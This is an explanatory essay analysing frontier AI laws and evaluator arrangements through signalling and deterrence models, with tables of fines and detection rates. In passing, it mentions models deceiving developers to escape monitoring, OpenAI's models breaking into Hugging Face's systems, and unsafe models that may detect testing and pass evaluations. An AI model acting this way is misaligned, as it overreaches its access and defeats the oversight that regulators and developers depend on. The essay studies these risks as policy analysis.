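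Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. A nonprofit whose purpose is to study frontier models loses a great deal if a company ends its access, so in the payoff table, future access can replace the future work worth 5. When an agreement lasts six weeks or four months, OpenAI can drop the evaluator by not renewing. A permanent arrangement reduces this pressure, but evaluators who stay for years may grow close to the staff they assess.

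An evaluator's right to publish counters a company's power to end its access, because the evaluator can explain why in public and others can draw their own conclusions. Apollo Research considers its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI essential to the agreement. Anthropic's first level of access gives evaluators less protection. When an evaluator needs approval to publish, outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means bad results or unfinished work, which is the problem Dye described.

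Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer block the findings and disclose only that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade more developers to take part, but it would make hosting evaluators a weaker signal of safety, because a developer with an unsafe model could invite them in and suppress the results. Without the clause, hosting exposes an unsafe developer to more damage than a safe one, which a costly signal requires.

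The paper recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter, with redactions only for narrowly defined reasons. It also suggests rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they can take a job with the developer or a competitor. Some American bank examiners already face a one-year wait. Rotation needs more qualified evaluators than exist today, so the paper suggests having staff outside the developer's offices review their embedded colleagues' findings instead.

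None of these measures takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The reform closest to Gujarat's would have AI companies pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would hire and assign evaluators. With only a handful of evaluators, assigning them at random would matter less than preventing developers from removing one for an unwelcome report. The body could also order back-checks, in which a second organisation repeats part of a review. At OpenAI, METR and Apollo Research will both examine alignment, so each may be able to check some of the other's conclusions. But both need OpenAI's permission to return, so their agreement would be less reassuring than agreement between evaluators that OpenAI couldn't turn away.

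## Frontier AI laws in the light of the theory

The frontier AI laws passed by December 2026 rely heavily on disclosure. The regulator in the base example can refuse a release, but none of these laws makes a developer wait for official approval. A developer with a safe model therefore has less to gain from proving its safety, because it can release the model anyway. The laws instead use penalties to deter false or missing disclosures, so their effect depends on how likely a regulator is to detect a violation and how much the developer then loses.

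### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026.

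The three states' laws cover nearly the same firms, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three concern catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models more broadly, but it requires testing and incident reporting only for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

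California added two laws about auditors in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| Law | What developers must disclose | Is testing required? | Who audits | Largest fine | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a summary of training data and, for systemic-risk models, serious incidents | Yes, for systemic-risk models | No compulsory auditor | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
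| California SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incidents within 15 days | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Nobody | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Only as the framework provides | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Only as the framework provides | An outside auditor that the developer hires every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |
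| California SB 813 | Nothing new | No | State-designated organisations, if the developer wants one | None for developers | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing new (auditors must register) | No | Registered auditors only | Auditors can lose their registration | January 2029 |

The 7% fine that Fryer cites applies to practices that the EU bans. For general-purpose models, fines are capped at 3% of revenue, so repairs that cost 1% of revenue save the developer money only if its chance of paying the maximum fine would otherwise be above one in three. With a 7% fine, the threshold would be one in seven.

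### Disclosure without a fixed test

SB 53 mostly resembles the disclosure game. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and acting on the results. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law sets no test, pass mark or minimum effort of its own. The regulator can therefore expect a large developer to have some results, which makes unravelling more likely, but it can't tell whether the assessment was thorough enough to find a danger.

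The duty to comply makes the framework a somewhat credible signal, because promising to test is riskier for a developer that expects to break the promise. But developers write their own promises, and one with an unsafe model can promise little. A developer can also change its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. To separate safe developers from unsafe ones, the framework would have to contain a commitment that only safe developers would be willing to make, and SB 53 doesn't specify one.

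SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so some statements that used to be cheap talk now carry a penalty. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that avoided looking for a danger can claim good faith more easily than one that found it and kept quiet, so the exemption could discourage testing. The size of this effect depends on whether courts think it reasonable to make safety claims without testing.

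The rules on incident reports have a similar weakness. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a slow internal investigation may postpone the deadline. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

Both states also define incidents narrowly. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer can count without such harm, but only if the model does it to escape monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm. The state therefore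 receives few reports of near misses and could hardly base penalties on them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the known damage was to a company's computers. A developer would probably have to report such an event only if it met the conditions for deception.

The EU AI Act comes closer to the combination of compulsory testing and disclosure that worked best in the disclosure game. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Companies can also sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. No one yet knows how often an unsafe model would pass these tests, especially if it can detect that it is being tested.

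The American laws also cover models that the public never sees. Under SB 53 and SB 315, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The state keeps these summaries confidential. This requirement makes it harder for a developer to hide the existence of a dangerous internal model. But Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal deployments, observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about such models. A short summary could mean that the developer hid a bad finding or that it assessed very little. The paper proposes disclosures that a regulator could compare across companies, such as how long models work without human steering and how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews.

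### Auditors that developers choose

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Because the law requires an audit every year, it avoids the commitment problem of the inspection game, in which the regulator stops auditing once developers seem honest. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting duties, but doesn't have to determine whether any model is safe. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass.

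The Illinois audit rules bar the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and they bar payment that depends on the result. This prevents the most direct way of buying a good report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year, so the auditor has a reason to please it. With the numbers used in the earlier auditor game, a regulator would have to repeat 94% of audits to keep such auditors honest, and the Illinois rules do not provide for any repeat audits.

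A second auditor might also struggle to reconstruct the first one's work. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, and the state ordinarily gets a redacted report. But the lead auditor must sign the report, and it must describe the audit's methods, the information it relied on and any conflicts of interest. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use and five years afterwards, so a later investigator could check it.

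Critics of the Illinois bill worried about who would do the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes one who said nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. The final law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. This objection is serious for audits of a model's safety, but weaker for audits of whether a developer followed its own framework. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise and safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the necessary independence.

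California considered compulsory audits too. According to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them, but only from 2030, so that the auditing industry had time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes this as the first such framework in the nation.

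A voluntary audit could work as a costly signal if its reward attracted safe developers more than unsafe ones, but the reward in SB 813 may attract unsafe developers more. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Suppose an audit lowers the damages a developer expects to pay by a quarter. In the earlier example, where two developers have a 5% and a 20% chance of causing harm of 40, the audit would save the safer one 0.5 and the riskier one 2. If the audit cost 1, only the riskier developer would buy it.

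The audit would separate the two developers as intended only if it cost less than 0.5 and the riskier developer's expected loss from a bad report were more than 1.5. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so that loss may be much less than 1.5. Customers or insurers could provide a better reward if they insisted on seeing the results.

AB 1405 addresses auditors' incentives. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state may remove auditors from the register for breaking its rules and refer them to the attorney general, and anyone can report misconduct. A dishonest auditor therefore risks losing future work, as in the auditor game, but the law relies on complaints instead of systematic repeat audits. It also forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a developer during an audit. An earlier version would have also barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterward.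 The shorter ban leaves auditors more reason to please a possible employer.

### What the fines can deter

Suppose a developer gains *G* by concealing a danger. If the regulator discovers this with probability *p*, the developer loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. Concealment then earns (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* on average, so the law deters it if

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *F*).

The next table applies this condition to a hypothetical gain of $100 million. It includes two stricter proposals that California did not adopt: the $10 million cap in an earlier version of SB 53, and the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which set fines for a first violation at up to 10% of computing costs, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports.

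| Rule | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 99% |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, later violations | $3 million | 97% |
| Earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | 91% |
| Vetoed 2024 bill, if computing cost $1 billion | $100 million | 50% |
| EU AI Act, if turnover is $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 6% |

Almost no regulator could achieve a detection rate of 99%. If a regulator has a 50% chance of discovering concealment, a $1 million fine deters only developers that would gain less than $1 million by hiding the danger. Even if an audit caught 80% of concealment in Illinois, a developer facing a first fine of $1 million could still expect to gain about $19 million by concealing it.

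These calculations use the maximum fines, and courts may impose less. They also assume that a developer loses the whole gain when the regulator finds out. SB 53's penalty clause provides for a fine but not for taking back profits. If the developer kept its $100 million, a single $1 million fine could never deter it, but the EU fine would still deter it at a detection rate of about 7%.

The American caps apply per violation, so a long concealment could cost more. Fines totaling $100 million would take 100 violations in California or 34 in Illinois. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations when a developer repeats the same falsehood in several documents. It also bans false statements by all frontier developers but provides a civil penalty only for those with revenue above $500 million.

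The formula leaves out other losses that may matter more than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions lost public goodwill and lawsuits by whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. Victims may also sue under other laws. If exposure cost the developer $500 million in lost business, on top of the $1 million fine and the lost gain, the necessary detection rate would fall from 99% to about 17%. The EU can also restrict a model or order it off the market, which could cost a large developer more than any fine. The comparison of fines therefore probably exaggerates how easily a developer can profit from concealment under the state laws, but nobody has measured these losses for frontier AI, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

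The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal penalty. With *F* at zero, the formula requires that detection be certain and that the developer lose its whole gain when the truth comes out. Any deterrence therefore has to come from reputation. Signing the accord signals that a developer is careful only if careless developers expect outsiders to discover that they broke their promises.

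A federal law with real duties could replace some of the state rules. Illinois will accept compliance with federal standards that it considers substantially equivalent to or stricter than its own, if they include independent audits. This gives developers a choice, as a menu does, but the options are meant to be about equally strict, so a developer's choice would reveal little about its risk.

### The case for disclosure laws

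Even if the fines are too small, disclosure laws create evidence that governments can use later. The paperwork that Fryer criticises still records what a developer claimed, and a former employee, an accident or another regulator can later show that the claim was false. Charnock and colleagues make this argument for disclosures about internal models, which they think would give outsiders a record to judge a developer's later claims and conduct against.

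SB 53 supports this use in several ways. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years and explain the redactions as far as secrecy permits. The state may pass incident reports and certain employee reports to the federal government, the legislature and other state agencies. Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents can report dangers to the state or federal authorities without retaliation, and large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel. Officers and directors see these internal reports at least every quarter, except those that accuse them. A director who had seen such a report would find it harder to claim that a false public statement was an honest mistake.

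Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering concealment immediately, and stored records give later investigators a 50% chance of discovering it if the regulator misses it. The total chance of discovery is 60%. In the example with a gain of $100 million, that is ten times the chance needed to deter concealment under the EU's law, but far below the 99% needed under California's. Good records therefore do not make up for a low fine, though they could support a larger penalty under another law.

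Compulsory disclosure also removes some innocent explanations for silence, so a missing summary is more suspicious when every large developer has to summarise its assessments. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but it considers their reports inconsistent and insufficient. Lawmakers may also learn from common reports which tests are worth requiring. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers.

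Developers can foresee that their disclosures may lead to stricter rules, and this ratchet effect gives them a reason to test and report less. The evidence they disclose is also selective, because each developer mostly decides what to assess. These problems weaken the case for relying on disclosure alone, but a regulator with no reports would have even less basis for choosing a test or proving that a developer lied.

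### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has a short history because most of the rules are new. Of the laws in the table, only the EU AI Act and SB 53 imposed duties on frontier developers during 2026. The EU made information requests in August 2026, the month its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began. A provider that receives a request hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it can't simply stay silent, because the European Commission can fine it for refusing to answer or giving misleading information.

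Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. From January 2027, the state must publish annual summaries of incident and employee reports, in anonymous and aggregated form. Illinois has until January 2029 to produce its first report. The public will therefore learn little about how any one developer behaves unless a case reaches court.

A low number of incident reports will be hard to interpret. Suppose 40% of developers would conceal an incident, the rest would report it, and each developer has a 20% chance of an incident in a given year. After a year without a report from a developer, the probability that it would conceal an incident rises only from 40% to 45%. The regulator would learn more from checking a developer's internal records than from waiting for reports.
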